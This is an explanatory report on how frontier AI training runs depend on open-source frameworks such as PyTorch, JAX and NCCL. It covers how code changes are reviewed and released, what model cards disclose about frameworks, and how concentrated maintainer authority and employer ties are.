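# How Frontier AI Training Depends on a Few Open-Source Frameworks and Their Maintainers

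## How outside code reaches a frontier training run

A frontier training run is the long computation that produces one of the most capable AI models. Tens of thousands of chips, and sometimes more than a hundred thousand, work on it together for weeks or months. The company that runs it (the developer) writes its own model code and prepares its own data. The software between the model code and the chips is called the training stack. Much of it comes from outside the company, partly from chip makers and partly from open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and offer to change.

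Anyone judging how exposed a run is to that outside code has to know what the run depends on, who can change it, and whether anyone would notice a bad change.

Software brings in the other packages it depends on, and those packages have dependencies of their own. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) traces these dependencies for 48 open-source projects that companies are known to use, and counts 11,508 packages and about 392 million lines of code. The dependencies add nearly four lines for every line in the 48 projects. The count includes some software that a training run doesn't use, such as tools for collecting data and serving finished models. It also leaves out the drivers that operate the chips, and for C and C++ projects it includes only the first layer of dependencies.

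### One training step, layer by layer

Training repeats one step an enormous number of times. The model makes predictions on a batch of examples, and a formula turns their errors into a single number, the loss. Software then computes the gradient: for each of the model's adjustable numbers, its weights, how much the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. Last, an optimiser moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In the simplest case,

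new weights = old weights − η × g

where g is the gradient and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the move.

Researchers write all this in a framework, a library that supplies the building blocks of models and computes gradients automatically. PyTorch and JAX are two examples, and *From silicon to softmax* (Gupta and Krishnan, 2025) names JAX as the framework Google DeepMind uses to build and train its models. Other libraries add to these frameworks. Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed split a model that is too big for one chip across many, and Optax supplies ready-made optimisers for JAX. Google Cloud's *Building production AI on Cloud TPUs with JAX* argues for using Optax because people who write their own optimiser may introduce a bug that damages the model in ways that are hard to diagnose. That is a fair argument for sharing code, but a bug in the shared code could damage models in the same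 way.

A chip cannot directly run a line of model code that multiplies two matrices. It needs a kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on a GPU (the graphics-derived chip on which most AI training runs) or another accelerator. An ML compiler turns model code into kernels. For a matrix multiplication, PyTorch's compiler, Inductor, can generate a kernel through Triton, a language and compiler for GPU kernels, use one built from Nvidia's CUTLASS templates, or fall back on ATen, PyTorch's own library of operations. In version 2.14, which PyTorch (2026) released on 2 September, Inductor tries the candidates and keeps the fastest. The same line of model code can therefore run through different projects' code on different chips, and the researcher who wrote it may not know which project's code it uses.

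JAX instead uses a compiler, XLA, which first converts the whole computation into a form that does not depend on any particular chip. At this stage, XLA merges operations and plans memory use. It then translates the result into a chip-specific form and finally into machine code. When XLA cannot yet optimise a new kind of operation, engineers write the kernel by hand in Pallas, an extension of JAX.

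For some common operations, the framework calls a maths library such as Nvidia's cuDNN, a collection of kernels that specialists have tuned. In October 2024, PyTorch added a cuDNN version of attention for Nvidia's H100 and newer GPUs (PyTorch, 2024). Attention is the operation a language model uses to relate each word to the others.

So far this is one chip's work. In the simplest arrangement for many chips, each of N chips holds a copy of the weights and computes a gradient from its own share of the examples. They then need the average,

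g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

and a communication library moves and adds up the numbers. On Nvidia hardware that library is usually NCCL or something derived from it. Every chip applies the same g, so a wrong sum goes into every copy of the weights at once. On Google's TPUs, the company's own AI chips, XLA divides the program between chips itself and the data travels over Google's own interconnect.

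The lowest layer is the driver, the software through which the operating system controls the chip. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a driver update can change how a chip carries out floating-point arithmetic (calculation with rounded decimals) and so alter the course of training. They make a similar point about container images, the software bundles in which training jobs run. Many developers start from an image that Nvidia publishes, and when Nvidia patches it, the environment changes for every job built on the new version.

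Some faults in these layers are much easier to notice than others. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists the causes of interruptions during 54 days of training Meta's largest Llama 3 model. Seven of the interruptions, 1.7% of the total, were timeouts from NCCL's watchdog, an alarm that goes off when communication stalls. Meta's engineers filed their cause under "unknown", but they knew that the run had stopped. A silent error is harder to notice because it produces a wrong numerical result with no error message. PyTorch 2.10 added a debugging aid that attaches a short fingerprint to the inputs and outputs of operations so that engineers can see where two computations begin to differ, though it is most useful when they already suspect a problem.

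### One code change, from proposal to package

Most work on PyTorch happens in public, which makes it a good project for following a change. Version 2.14 alone included 2,995 commits, or recorded changes, from 487 contributors.

A change starts as a pull request, a proposal on the code-hosting site GitHub to merge edits into the project. Anyone can open one, but the code in it can do nothing until a machine runs it.

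Outside code first runs in continuous integration (CI), where machines automatically build and test each proposed change. Malicious code could steal any credentials those machines hold. On a self-hosted runner, a machine that the project operates itself instead of renting from GitHub, the code might also leave something behind to interfere with later jobs. PyTorch therefore holds back the tests on an outsider's proposal until a maintainer, a person with authority to approve changes, clicks "Approve and run". The project has to trust that the maintainer has read the code first. According to *About PyTorch CI*, a thread on the project's developer forum, the project assigns every outside pull request to a maintainer with write permission, and maintainers do not have to work for any particular company.

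AI models now do some of this work, which adds the model and the person supervising it to the parties that must be trusted. *mergedog* (ezyang, 2026), a post by a developer with merge rights in PyTorch, describes a tool that passes failed tests from an approved pull request to Anthropic's model Claude. Claude either writes a fix or classifies the failures as unrelated to the change. In one case it repaired two files in about four minutes, and the fix was merged without going back to the original contributor. The tool ties trust to the exact code and visible discussion that the maintainer approved, and it halts if anything arrives later from an untrusted source. ezyang says this is needed because running a language model on outsiders' code is dangerous and CI machines will execute whatever the model writes.

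Most people who call open-source code "reviewed" are thinking of the approval stage. PyTorch has module maintainers, who look after parts of the code, and above them a few core maintainers, who oversee the whole project and administer its GitHub organisation. Under the governance rules that PyTorch published with version 2.1, approval by one maintainer of either kind was enough for a merge. The requirements for becoming a maintainer vary by module. Under rules that PyTorch (2026) posted in May, a candidate for the build and CI code needs six commits to that part of the project, at least one of them in the last six months. Current maintainers then vote over at least two business days, and the candidate normally needs at least three net votes in favour and no objections.

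That is not a high bar for code that builds and tests everything else, although the voters presumably know the candidate's work. If a maintainer approves malicious code, it enters the main copy of the project, where it can alter numerical results or give attackers access to users' machines. This could happen because a maintainer is careless, because someone hijacks a maintainer's account, or because an attacker earns trust through years of good behaviour, as happened before the xz backdoor of 2024.

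A maintainer or the contributor merges a change by typing a command to a bot, which by default waits for the required tests to pass. PyTorch's *Bot commands*, a page last updated in August 2022, documents a force option that lets someone with merge rights "merge without checking anything", provided that they give a reason for the record. On the forum thread a project member advises against forced merges, but they still happen. For example, ezyang used one on a change with seven failed tests, after Claude had attributed the failures to network trouble, a timeout and a test that was already failing elsewhere. The judgement may well have been right.

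Every few months the team turns the main copy into a release. Engineers split off a release branch, build candidates from it, fix what breaks and publish the last candidate. For version 2.14, PyTorch (2026) shortened this period to about three weeks, from the week of 10 August to 2 September, and named three release managers. The output is a set of wheels, the prebuilt Python packages that most people use to install a framework. According to PyTorch's release guide for version 2.6, someone with the right permissions starts the build by attaching a version tag to the code.

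Whoever controls the build machines can add code that no reviewer saw, because it never appears in the public source. Something similar happened in early 2026 to LiteLLM, an open-source library for calling AI models. Attackers got in through a compromised dependency in its automated build and release system and published a version that stole cloud credentials, login keys and the secrets of computing clusters. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a package from a compromised build system can still carry valid signatures, because the legitimate system did produce it. A provenance attestation, a signed statement of which source code and build system produced a package, has the same weakness.

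The last public stop is a package index, which for most users is PyPI, the default source for Python's installer. PyTorch also runs its own download site, and some wheels, such as those for Python 3.15 in version 2.14, appear only there. According to PyTorch's release instructions, running the release scripts requires access to the project's Amazon cloud account and its PyPI repositories. Someone who stole that access could publish a wheel that had skipped every earlier stage. Once installed on a training cluster, the wheel would run with the permissions of the job that loaded it. Depending on those permissions, it could copy credentials or model weights, change results, or crash the run.

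### What a pinned version or an internal copy changes

Engineers at a careful developer pin each package, meaning that they fix its exact version, or keep an internal copy and modify it, rather than installing whatever the package index offers on the day a run begins. This stage relies on the developer's own staff, who choose which outside code to import and when. Pinning keeps out malicious changes made later to the upstream project (the public project from which the code was copied), but it doesn't remove any already in the pinned version.

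Developers also have to update their pinned versions. PyTorch issues patch releases only for the latest minor version, so a developer on an older one must carry over fixes by hand or upgrade. A developer that buys new chips will also want software that can use them, and version 2.14 added compiler support for Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of GPUs. Sometimes upstream projects remove an option. PyTorch's *Notice* (2026) lists version 2.14 as the last with prebuilt wheels for the 12.x series of CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs. From 2.15, anyone who stays on CUDA 12.6 has to build PyTorch from source.

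A company that heavily modifies open-source code can still depend on the original. Meta trained Llama 3 with NCCLX, its own version of NCCL, and developed it much further for Llama 4. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) reports that NCCLX cut the time per training step by up to 12%. But NCCLX still contains the original NCCL code, and a model's calls go either to that code or to Meta's new code. An audit of Meta's additions alone would therefore miss any problems inherited from NCCL. Code also flows from companies back to open-source projects. Meta published NCCLX in a public repository, torchcomms, and PyTorch 2.14 includes a new communication component that its engineers ported from torchcomms.

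An internal copy may also be up to date. According to an archived PyTorch note for maintainers, every merged pull request also updated the copy inside Facebook (now Meta). A copy that follows upstream this closely gets each change almost immediately, before the release team has tested it.

Any delay helps only if somebody finds the problem in the meantime. Thousands of other users are likely to run into a wheel that crashes, and one that sends credentials to a stranger leaves traces on the network. A small change to the arithmetic is harder to detect. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that training the model again on clean software and comparing the results doesn't work, because the order in which GPUs do their work varies, rounding errors vary with it, and the differences build up over millions of steps. Even two untampered runs of the same procedure produce different weights, so a mismatch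 is not evidence of tampering.

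## Finding out which frameworks frontier runs use

Most outsiders never see the full list of software used in a frontier run, so they have to piece it together from model cards (short documents that companies publish alongside a model), technical papers, public code and job advertisements. Some of these sources are much stronger evidence than others.

### Grading the evidence

The best public evidence is a developer's own statement about a named model, because the developer knows which software it used and the statement ties that software to a particular run. However, a model card may describe the whole training stack in a single line.

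Technical reports and incident reports come next. Engineers who explain how they scaled a system, or why it failed, name parts that a model card leaves out. Si and colleagues, for example, describe how NCCLX, Meta's communication library, still relies on Nvidia's original NCCL code for some calls. But a technical report may describe a system rather than a particular run, and incident reports over-represent parts whose failures are easy to notice. Some incident reports, such as Anthropic's 2025 report on serving errors, are weak evidence about training because they are about running finished models for users.

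Published training code can be more precise than any report, because it shows which libraries it loads and sometimes which versions. It is weaker evidence than a report, though, because outsiders can't tell whether the company ran that code or a private variant. Tutorials and customer guides are even weaker evidence. Google Cloud's guide recommends the optimiser library Optax to people who train models on its chips, but that doesn't prove Google used Optax for Gemini.

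Job advertisements and staff commits are the weakest evidence. An advertisement for engineers who know JAX suggests that some team at the company uses it, but perhaps only for research that never reaches a large run. Meta's engineers ported a communication component into PyTorch 2.14, so Meta evidently invests in PyTorch, but their commits don't show which models Meta trains with it.

Any of this evidence can become outdated. A two-year-old model card is still excellent evidence about the model it describes, but it is much weaker evidence about what the company is training now.

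### OpenAI's statement about gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company trained both on Nvidia H100 GPUs using PyTorch and expert-optimised Triton kernels. The larger model took 2.1 million H100-hours to train, and the smaller one took almost ten times fewer. OpenAI also used Flash Attention, a family of algorithms that reduce the memory needed to compute attention. The tokenizer, which splits text into the units a model reads, is available in OpenAI's open-source TikToken library.

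This is strong evidence, but the card's sentence about PyTorch describes pretraining, the phase in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The card's account of post-training, in which the models learned to reason and use tools, describes methods but names no framework. OpenAI also says its staff used a "field-leading training stack" to fine-tune the larger model when testing for dangerous abilities, but the card doesn't list what is in that stack. Changing frameworks between phases would be a lot of trouble for little gain, so OpenAI probably used PyTorch for post-training too.

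The gpt-oss runs were also small by frontier standards. A run on 50,000 chips for 30 days uses

50,000 × 30 × 24 = 36 million chip-hours,

about seventeen times what the larger gpt-oss model needed. Nor was that model OpenAI's best at the time: in the company's own tests it approached the accuracy of o4-mini, a closed model. OpenAI reports using post-training techniques similar to those behind another closed model, o3, but two models can share techniques without sharing software. Still, a company has little reason to maintain one framework for its open models and another for its closed ones. PyTorch is a sensible working assumption for OpenAI's flagships, as long as nobody mistakes it for a disclosure.

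Knowing the chip also helps identify a run's software. A run on H100s almost certainly depends on Nvidia's driver and CUDA. It probably also depends on NCCL or something derived from it, but the card doesn't name a communication library, and OpenAI could have written its own.

### Google's chain of model cards

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) states in one line that Google trained the model with JAX and ML Pathways. Pathways is Google's system for coordinating computation across a very large number of chips. The card links to JAX's public code on GitHub, but its link for Pathways leads to a blog post introducing the idea, so an auditor relying on the card can read the code for JAX but not for Pathways.

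Google trained Gemini 3 Pro on its own TPUs, so the training software also includes XLA, though the model card's software entry doesn't mention it. Google also states that the model is not a modification of an earlier one, which means it wasn't built on an older run that used different software. The card for Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash*, from the previous generation, has the same sentence about software.

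Several later cards refer readers to earlier ones for the software. Google built Gemini 3.1 Pro on Gemini 3 Pro, and the software entry in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) only points to the 3 Pro card. The chain is longer for the smaller Flash models. For software, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), a card from August, refers to *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), which refers to *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026). That card refers to the *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025), which names JAX and ML Pathways. In September Google released another Flash model, which *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) describes as built on 3.7 Flash.

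At least some of the training behind 3.6 Flash must have happened after Google published the statement at the end of this chain. Google DeepMind gives the model a knowledge cutoff of March 2026, meaning that its training data runs to about that month, but the 3 Flash card dates from December 2025. Anyone who relies on the pointers is therefore assuming that the software stayed the same in between.

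That assumption is probably right, because Google went on naming the same software elsewhere. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Card* (March 2026) and *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (30 July 2026) both list JAX and ML Pathways. The second is especially useful because Google built the robotics model on 3.5 Flash, a model in the middle of the chain, and trained it further on data about physical and spatial reasoning. Its listing of the same software makes a change of framework between 3 Flash and 3.7 Flash less likely, but doesn't rule out a change of version or a rewrite of some internal part.

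Gemini 4 is a new generation, so the pointers in the Gemini 3 cards don't cover it. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index lists a card for Gemini 4 Argon, last updated on 13 October 2026, and the card's software entry is the place to look for a direct statement of the framework used. The index's newest entry is dated 5 November, but it has no card for Gemini 4 Carbon, which *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced on 28 October. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*), too late for an index of that date.

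Gemini 4 very likely uses JAX. Google named JAX for two generations in a row and again in July 2026, and replacing a framework means rewriting model code and retuning it for the chips. But this is an inference from past practice, so it deserves a lower grade than a statement about Gemini 4 itself.

### The evidence by developer

For Meta, the useful evidence comes from technical reports, which describe communication between chips in more detail than either OpenAI's card or Google's. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that the Llama 3 training run used NCCLX and that Meta's engineers diagnosed stalled communication with a recorder built into PyTorch. Si and colleagues describe how NCCLX was developed further for Llama 4.

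In the table, confidence means confidence that the developer used the listed components to train that model.

| Developer and model | Date of source | Components named | Kind of source | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | PyTorch, Triton, Flash Attention, TikToken's tokenizer | Statement about a named model (OpenAI) | High for pretraining; PyTorch likely for post-training |
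| Google: Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | JAX, ML Pathways | Statement about a named model (Google DeepMind) | High |
| Google: Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | JAX, ML Pathways | Statement about a named model (Google DeepMind) | High |
| Google: Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | JAX, ML Pathways | Statement about a named model (Google DeepMind) | High |
| Google: Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | None directly | Pointer to the Gemini 3 Pro card (Google DeepMind) | Fairly high for JAX and ML Pathways |
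| Google: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | March 2026 | JAX, ML Pathways | Statement about a named model (Google DeepMind) | High |
| Google: Gemini 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Flash | May to August 2026 | None directly | Pointers that end at the Gemini 3 Flash card (Google DeepMind) | Fairly high for JAX and ML Pathways |
| Google: Gemini Robotics ER 2 | July 2026 | JAX, ML Pathways | Statement about a named model (Google DeepMind) | High |
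| Google: Gemini 4 family | October to November 2026 | JAX and ML Pathways, by inference only | Continuity with earlier models | Moderate |
| Meta: Llama 3 | 2024 | NCCLX, PyTorch | Technical report | High |
| Meta: Llama 4 | 2025 | NCCLX, which includes NCCL code | Technical report (Si and colleagues) | High for NCCLX; PyTorch likely |

The table omits Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot, Mistral and Nvidia, so it can't support a claim about what most frontier developers use. These developers may still have disclosed information about their frameworks, and the same grading applies to anything they have published.

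Of the three companies in the table, OpenAI and Meta both use PyTorch. Triton is listed only in OpenAI's row, but a company that uses PyTorch's compiler can depend on Triton without writing any Triton code. Both companies' runs also depend on Nvidia's driver and CUDA, and very probably on NCCL code in some form. NCCLX is Meta's own library, although its code is public.

JAX, XLA and Pathways appear only on Google's side. JAX is open to anyone, so a row for another developer could change that.

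No framework, compiler or communication library in the table is known to serve all three companies. A malicious change to PyTorch could reach OpenAI and Meta but, as far as the cards show, not Gemini's training. A bad change to XLA would put Gemini at risk but probably not affect the other two. The companies may still share more basic software. PyTorch and JAX are both Python libraries, for instance, so a flaw in Python itself could affect all three.

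### What the statements leave out

The software entries in the OpenAI and Google cards give no version numbers. If PyTorch announced that two of its past releases contained malicious code, a reader of the gpt-oss card could not tell whether OpenAI had used either one in its training run.

Dates can narrow down which PyTorch code a run could have used. The gpt-oss models have a knowledge cutoff of June 2024, and OpenAI published their model card on 5 August 2025, so pretraining must have finished between those dates. A flaw that first entered PyTorch in 2026, such as one new in version 2.14, cannot have affected it. But several PyTorch releases came out between those dates. In October 2024, for example, PyTorch added a cuDNN version of attention for H100s. The card doesn't show whether OpenAI's copy of PyTorch included that code, let alone whether the run used it.

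The cards also don't distinguish a public release from an internal fork, a copy the company has modified for its own use. "PyTorch" could mean the public package or a build with hundreds of private changes. This matters to an assessor because a fork may lack a flaw found in the public release, if the company froze its copy earlier or replaced the affected part. It may also contain flaws that no outside reviewer has had a chance to see. The boundary is even harder to draw at Google, which both trains Gemini and leads the development of JAX.

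Readers also wouldn't expect a model card to list smaller packages, such as the one through which attackers reached LiteLLM. OpenAI's card names four software components and algorithms, and Google's software entries name two. Even a small fraction of the 11,508 packages that Cesarano and Monperrus counted would far exceed that.

An assessor with access to the developer can close most of these gaps by asking for the company's private patches, the driver version on the machines, and a list of every package in the training container with its exact version and checksum (a fingerprint of the file). Post-training needs a separate request if it ran in a different container. An assessor without that access should treat the named framework as known and its version as unknown, and must infer most of the software beneath it from the chip.

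### What "90%+ adoption" measures

People often express PyTorch's dominance as a percentage. Soumith Chintala led PyTorch for almost eight years, and when he left Meta, the company that created it, he wrote in *Leaving Meta and PyTorch* (2025) that the project had gone from nothing to "90%+ adoption in AI". He was unusually well placed to know, since he said he had every major AI company and hardware vendor on speed dial. But he was writing a farewell to his own project, and he doesn't cite a survey, explain how he got the figure, or say what it is a percentage of.

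The population makes a large difference. Suppose that each developer i has a weight wᵢ, and that uᵢ is 1 if the developer trains with PyTorch and 0 if it doesn't. PyTorch's share is then

share = (w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ).

A framework's share depends on what is counted. If nine of ten developers use PyTorch and the tenth uses JAX, PyTorch's share is 90% when every developer counts equally. If developers are weighted by chip-hours and the JAX user accounts for 40% of the total, PyTorch's share is 60%. A count of research papers would give another number, dominated by academics and small teams whose runs are very unlike frontier runs.

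Download counts are a poor guide to which frameworks frontier runs use. A CI machine that reinstalls PyTorch for every test adds to the total each time, while a frontier developer with an internal copy may add almost nothing.

"Adoption" is also ambiguous. It could mean that a company uses PyTorch for its main training runs, or only that some team there uses it for something. In the looser sense, a company can adopt both PyTorch and JAX, so the two frameworks' shares can add up to more than 100%. Chintala also writes that PyTorch is in production at virtually every major AI company. That could be true of Google, even though it trained Gemini 3 Pro with JAX, because other teams there could use PyTorch.

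The 90% figure is therefore believable as a rough estimate of PyTorch's share of AI work in general, but there is no clear basis for using it to estimate how much frontier training would be exposed to a flaw in PyTorch. It also can't establish which framework a particular run used. An assessor who relied on it to assume that Gemini 3 Pro ran on PyTorch would have audited the wrong framework.

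## Measuring how few people and employers control the code

Once an assessor knows that a run used PyTorch, the next step is to find out how many people could have changed PyTorch and who employs them. Contributor counts overstate the size of this group because most contributors can't approve changes. Version 2.13 contained 3,328 commits from 526 contributors, according to the Korean user group's release notice, *PyTorch 2.13 출시 공지* (파이토치 한국 사용자 모임, 2026). The list of maintainers that PyTorch shipped with version 2.6 has 57 active people, excluding those who look after separate libraries such as TorchVision.

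### Four measures of concentration

The bus factor is the smallest number of people whose loss would stall a project. A common way to estimate it is to assign each file to the person who wrote most of it, remove the people with the most files one at a time, and stop when more than half of the files have no owner. Suppose a project has 100 files and its top three authors own 30, 15 and 10 of them. Without the top two, 55 files still have an owner. Without all three, 45 do, so the bus factor is 3.

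This estimate is cheap, but it measures knowledge of the code and not authority over it. It also leaves out people who know a file well from years of reviewing it. And a stalled project is a different problem from a sabotaged one. Adding approvers makes a stall less likely, but it also gives an attacker more accounts to try. If each of n accounts had a 0.1% chance of being hijacked in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one hijacking would be

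1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ,

or about 0.9% for nine accounts and 5.5% for 57. The 0.1% is invented, but the chance rises with n whatever the true figure is.

The share of commits by the top contributors is even easier to calculate, because the commit history is public. An assessor adds up the commits by, say, the ten most active contributors and divides by the total. An average can't replace this share because it doesn't show how commits are distributed. Version 2.13 averaged 6.3 commits per contributor, which could mean that most people wrote about six, or that 500 people wrote one each and the other 26 wrote about 109 each. However, the share gives a corrected spelling mistake the same weight as a rewritten matrix multiplication.

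To calculate each reviewer's share of approvals, an assessor needs to know who approved each change, which PyTorch's commit messages can include. For example, the message for *Adding the maintainers approved in 2023Q1 Core Maintainers meeting* ends with an "Approved by" line that lists three people. A fair count splits the credit for each change equally among its approvers, so each of these three gets a third. A reviewer's share is the sum of these credits divided by the number of changes. The weakness of this measure is that the record doesn't show whether a reviewer spent an hour on the code or ten seconds.

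The employer concentration index is the sum of the squares of each employer's share:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ².

Economists use the same formula to measure how concentrated a market is. H is 1 if all the maintainers work for one company and 1/n if they are split equally among n companies. The index gives every maintainer equal weight and leaves out other kinds of influence, such as paying for the test machines. It also goes out of date whenever a maintainer changes employers.

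### Counting approvers before authors

Judging exposure to a malicious change should start with counting the people who can approve code. Someone who has written a thousand commits but has no approval rights still needs a maintainer to accept the next one, and a maintainer can approve a change that goes out to every user even after a year of writing no code. Authorship still matters indirectly, because projects choose their maintainers from among regular contributors and reviewers probably check a trusted colleague's code less carefully.

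A reasonable procedure is:

1. List everyone who can approve changes to the parts of the project that the run uses. Start from the published list of maintainers, and ask the project which accounts actually have write permission, since the two may differ.
2. Collect a year of merged changes and calculate each reviewer's share of approvals, with bots counted separately.
3. Find each approver's current employer, and note the source and its date. Calculate the employer index once by people and once by approvals.
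4. Remove the busiest approvers one at a time and see which parts of the code lose their last active reviewer.

The two versions of the employer index in step 3 can differ a lot. Suppose one company employs five of a project's ten maintainers, and the other five each work for a different employer. The index by people is 0.25 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.30. If the company's five maintainers give 90% of the approvals and the others give 2% each, the index by approvals is about 0.81.

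### PyTorch's core maintainers, then and now

PyTorch's announcement of two new core maintainers is unusually convenient, because it gives an employer for all seven members of the group. The newcomers were Alban Desmaison of Meta and Piotr Bialecki of Nvidia. Gregory Chanan, Edward Yang, Nikita Shulga and Soumith Chintala also worked for Meta, and Dmytro Dzhulgakov worked for Fireworks.ai. With five people at Meta and one at each of the other companies, the index is

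H = (5/7)² + (1/7)² + (1/7)² = 27/49 ≈ 0.55.

That is as concentrated as a group split evenly among 49/27, or about 1.8, employers. The chance that two core maintainers picked at random both worked for Meta is

5/7 × 4/6 = 10/21 ≈ 0.48.

The index is a little higher because it corresponds to picking twice from the full group, so the same person can be picked both times.

The announcement was most likely posted between June 2024 and January 2025. The project's forum numbers its threads in order, and the announcement has a higher number than the thread for a meeting that PyTorch (2024) scheduled for 7 June. Both newcomers are already on the list in version 2.6, released on 29 January 2025 according to *Weekly Project News*, a newsletter about the project.

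The group still consisted of the same seven people when PyTorch (2025) announced a meeting for 5 December, but Chintala had left Meta by then. If nobody else had changed employers, Meta employed four of the seven and the index had fallen to 19/49, or about 0.39. Core maintainers keep their position when they change employers, so one resignation can lower the index by a third without changing anyone's authority over the code.

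In January 2026, Alban's *New Core Maintainers Announcement* welcomed Natalia Gimelshein, Horace He and Joe Spisak as core maintainers. PyTorch's *Core Maintainer Meeting April 17th* (2026) listed Dzhulgakov as emeritus, the project's term for a former maintainer, which left nine. PyTorch's list for its 21 August meeting has the same nine names, with Desmaison as lead, but doesn't give their employers.

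An assessor has to look those up one by one. PyTorch's page for its October 2026 conference describes Yang and Desmaison as research engineers at Meta. Chintala became chief technology officer of Thinking Machines Lab in January, according to the conference organiser AI Engineer. Spisak had been a product director at Meta, but SXSW London's speaker profile, *Joe Spisak*, lists his employer as Reflection AI, another AI developer. The older announcement is usable for Chanan, Shulga and Bialecki, but it is dated. Assuming those three haven't moved, Meta employs at least four of the nine, and the exact number depends on where Gimelshein and He work.

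| Date | Core maintainers | At Meta | Employer index | Chance that two picked at random both work for Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement, 2024 or January 2025 | 7 | 5 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| December 2025 | 7 | 4 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| August 2026, if neither Gimelshein nor He works for Meta | 9 | 4 | 0.26 to 0.33 | 0.17 |
| August 2026, if one of them does | 9 | 5 | 0.36 to 0.38 | 0.28 |
| August 2026, if both do | 9 | 6 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

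The ranges allow for the possibility that a core maintainer outside Meta shares an employer with another. In every case the index is lower than it was when PyTorch made the announcement. It is less clear whether Meta still employs a majority of the core maintainers, because employing either of the two would give it one.

All of this depends on the three older entries. An assessor who accepted only evidence from after the announcement could place Meta's share between two and seven of the nine, and the index between 0.14 and 0.63. Three emails would greatly narrow these ranges, and they are worth sending before anyone puts a figure in a risk assessment.

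Even an exact figure for employer concentration helps mainly in assessing risks that come through an employer, such as a company pressing its staff to approve something, or an intruder on one company's network reaching several maintainers at once. It is almost no help in assessing the risk that someone hijacks one maintainer's personal account, because the employer hardly matters there.

### Modules with one maintainer or none

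Core maintainers are a small part of the approving group, and most don't specialise in, for example, random number generation. PyTorch's maintainers page for version 2.13, last updated on 5 June 2026, lists active and emeritus maintainers for each part of the code. The table compares its counts with those in the 2.6 list.

| Part of PyTorch | What it does | Active maintainers, version 2.6 | Active maintainers, June 2026 |
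|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed | Splits training across chips | 6 | 9 |
| Build + CI | Builds and tests every change | 5 | 5 |
| torch.nn | Supplies the building blocks of models | 3 | 3 |
| torch.optim | Supplies optimisers | 3 | 3 |
| Distributions & RNG | Generates random numbers | 3 | 1 |
| Multiprocessing | Shares data between processes on one machine | 0 | 1 |
| Linear algebra | Inverts and factorises matrices | 1 | 1 |
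| AArch64 CPU | Supports Arm processors | 1 | 1 |
| PrivateUse1 | Lets outside teams connect their own chips | Not listed | 1 |
| NestedTensor | Handles batches of items with different lengths | 5 | 0 |
| Sparse | Handles matrices that are mostly zeros | 0 | 0 |
| Fast Fourier transform | Computes Fourier transforms | 0 | 0 |

Windows support, PowerPC support and the separate libraries TorchText and TorchAudio also have only emeritus maintainers, but a frontier language model run is unlikely to use any of them. The code for random numbers and multiprocessing is more of a concern. Training code uses random numbers to set a model's initial weights and often to shuffle its data, and a subtle flaw in how they are generated wouldn't crash anything. The parts that frontier runs depend on most, such as the distributed code, are better maintained.

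A module with a zero in the table won't necessarily stall, because any core maintainer can approve changes to it. But a maintainer who approves a change to the Fourier transforms, for example, may not know the mathematics well enough to notice something odd.

Adding up the maintainers under each heading also overestimates how many people the project could do without, because the same people appear under several headings. In June 2026 torch.nn and torch.optim had three maintainers each, but Desmaison and Joel Schlosser were two of the three in both. If those two left, each module would have one. Desmaison is also the only active maintainer for multiprocessing and one of the five for build and CI. In the 2.6 list, Desmaison appears under six headings and Yang under five.

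These lists change quickly, so they need a date. PyTorch's April 2026 list has Ke Wen as an emeritus maintainer of the distributed code, but the June list has Wen as active again and adds Kapil Sharma. In June, the distributed code had nine active maintainers and 11 emeritus ones. Such turnover is normal for a project whose maintainers mostly have full-time jobs, but someone has to remember to remove each departing maintainer's permissions.

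Text copies of the June page can show no names under autograd (the part that computes gradients), the Inductor compiler or CUDA, although the source file for version 2.6 lists three active maintainers for autograd, five for Inductor and four for CUDA. An assessor who uses a script to collect the names should open the page in a browser, or read the source file, before reporting that a module has no maintainer.

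The page doesn't give employers either, but conference programmes give a few. The April 2026 programme of PyTorch Conference (2026) lists Tristan Rice, who maintains distributed code, and Elias Ellison, who maintains part of the compiler's support for CUDA, as Meta staff. A handful of speakers is a poor sample because companies choose whom to send. A proper index for module maintainers would need the employer of every active maintainer.

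### JAX, Triton and the kernel libraries

PyTorch's figures don't apply to the other projects in a training stack. If a run uses FlashAttention's attention kernel, the people who can approve changes to FlashAttention matter as much for that kernel as PyTorch's maintainers do. Even if the library is small, the kernel runs at every training step.

The same procedure works for these projects, but the most informative measures differ. If Google employs everyone who can approve changes to JAX, the employer index is 1 whether there are three approvers or sixty, so an assessor learns more from the number of approvers and how evenly they share the work. The same goes for Nvidia's CUTLASS. A count for Triton needs to include engineers from other companies as well as from the one that started the project. Meta (2026), for instance, includes Triton among the roadmaps that its PyTorch team publishes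 every half-year. For FlashAttention, and for any small library that grew out of research, the first number to get is how many people approved a change in the past year.

### AI-written code and the reviewers' workload

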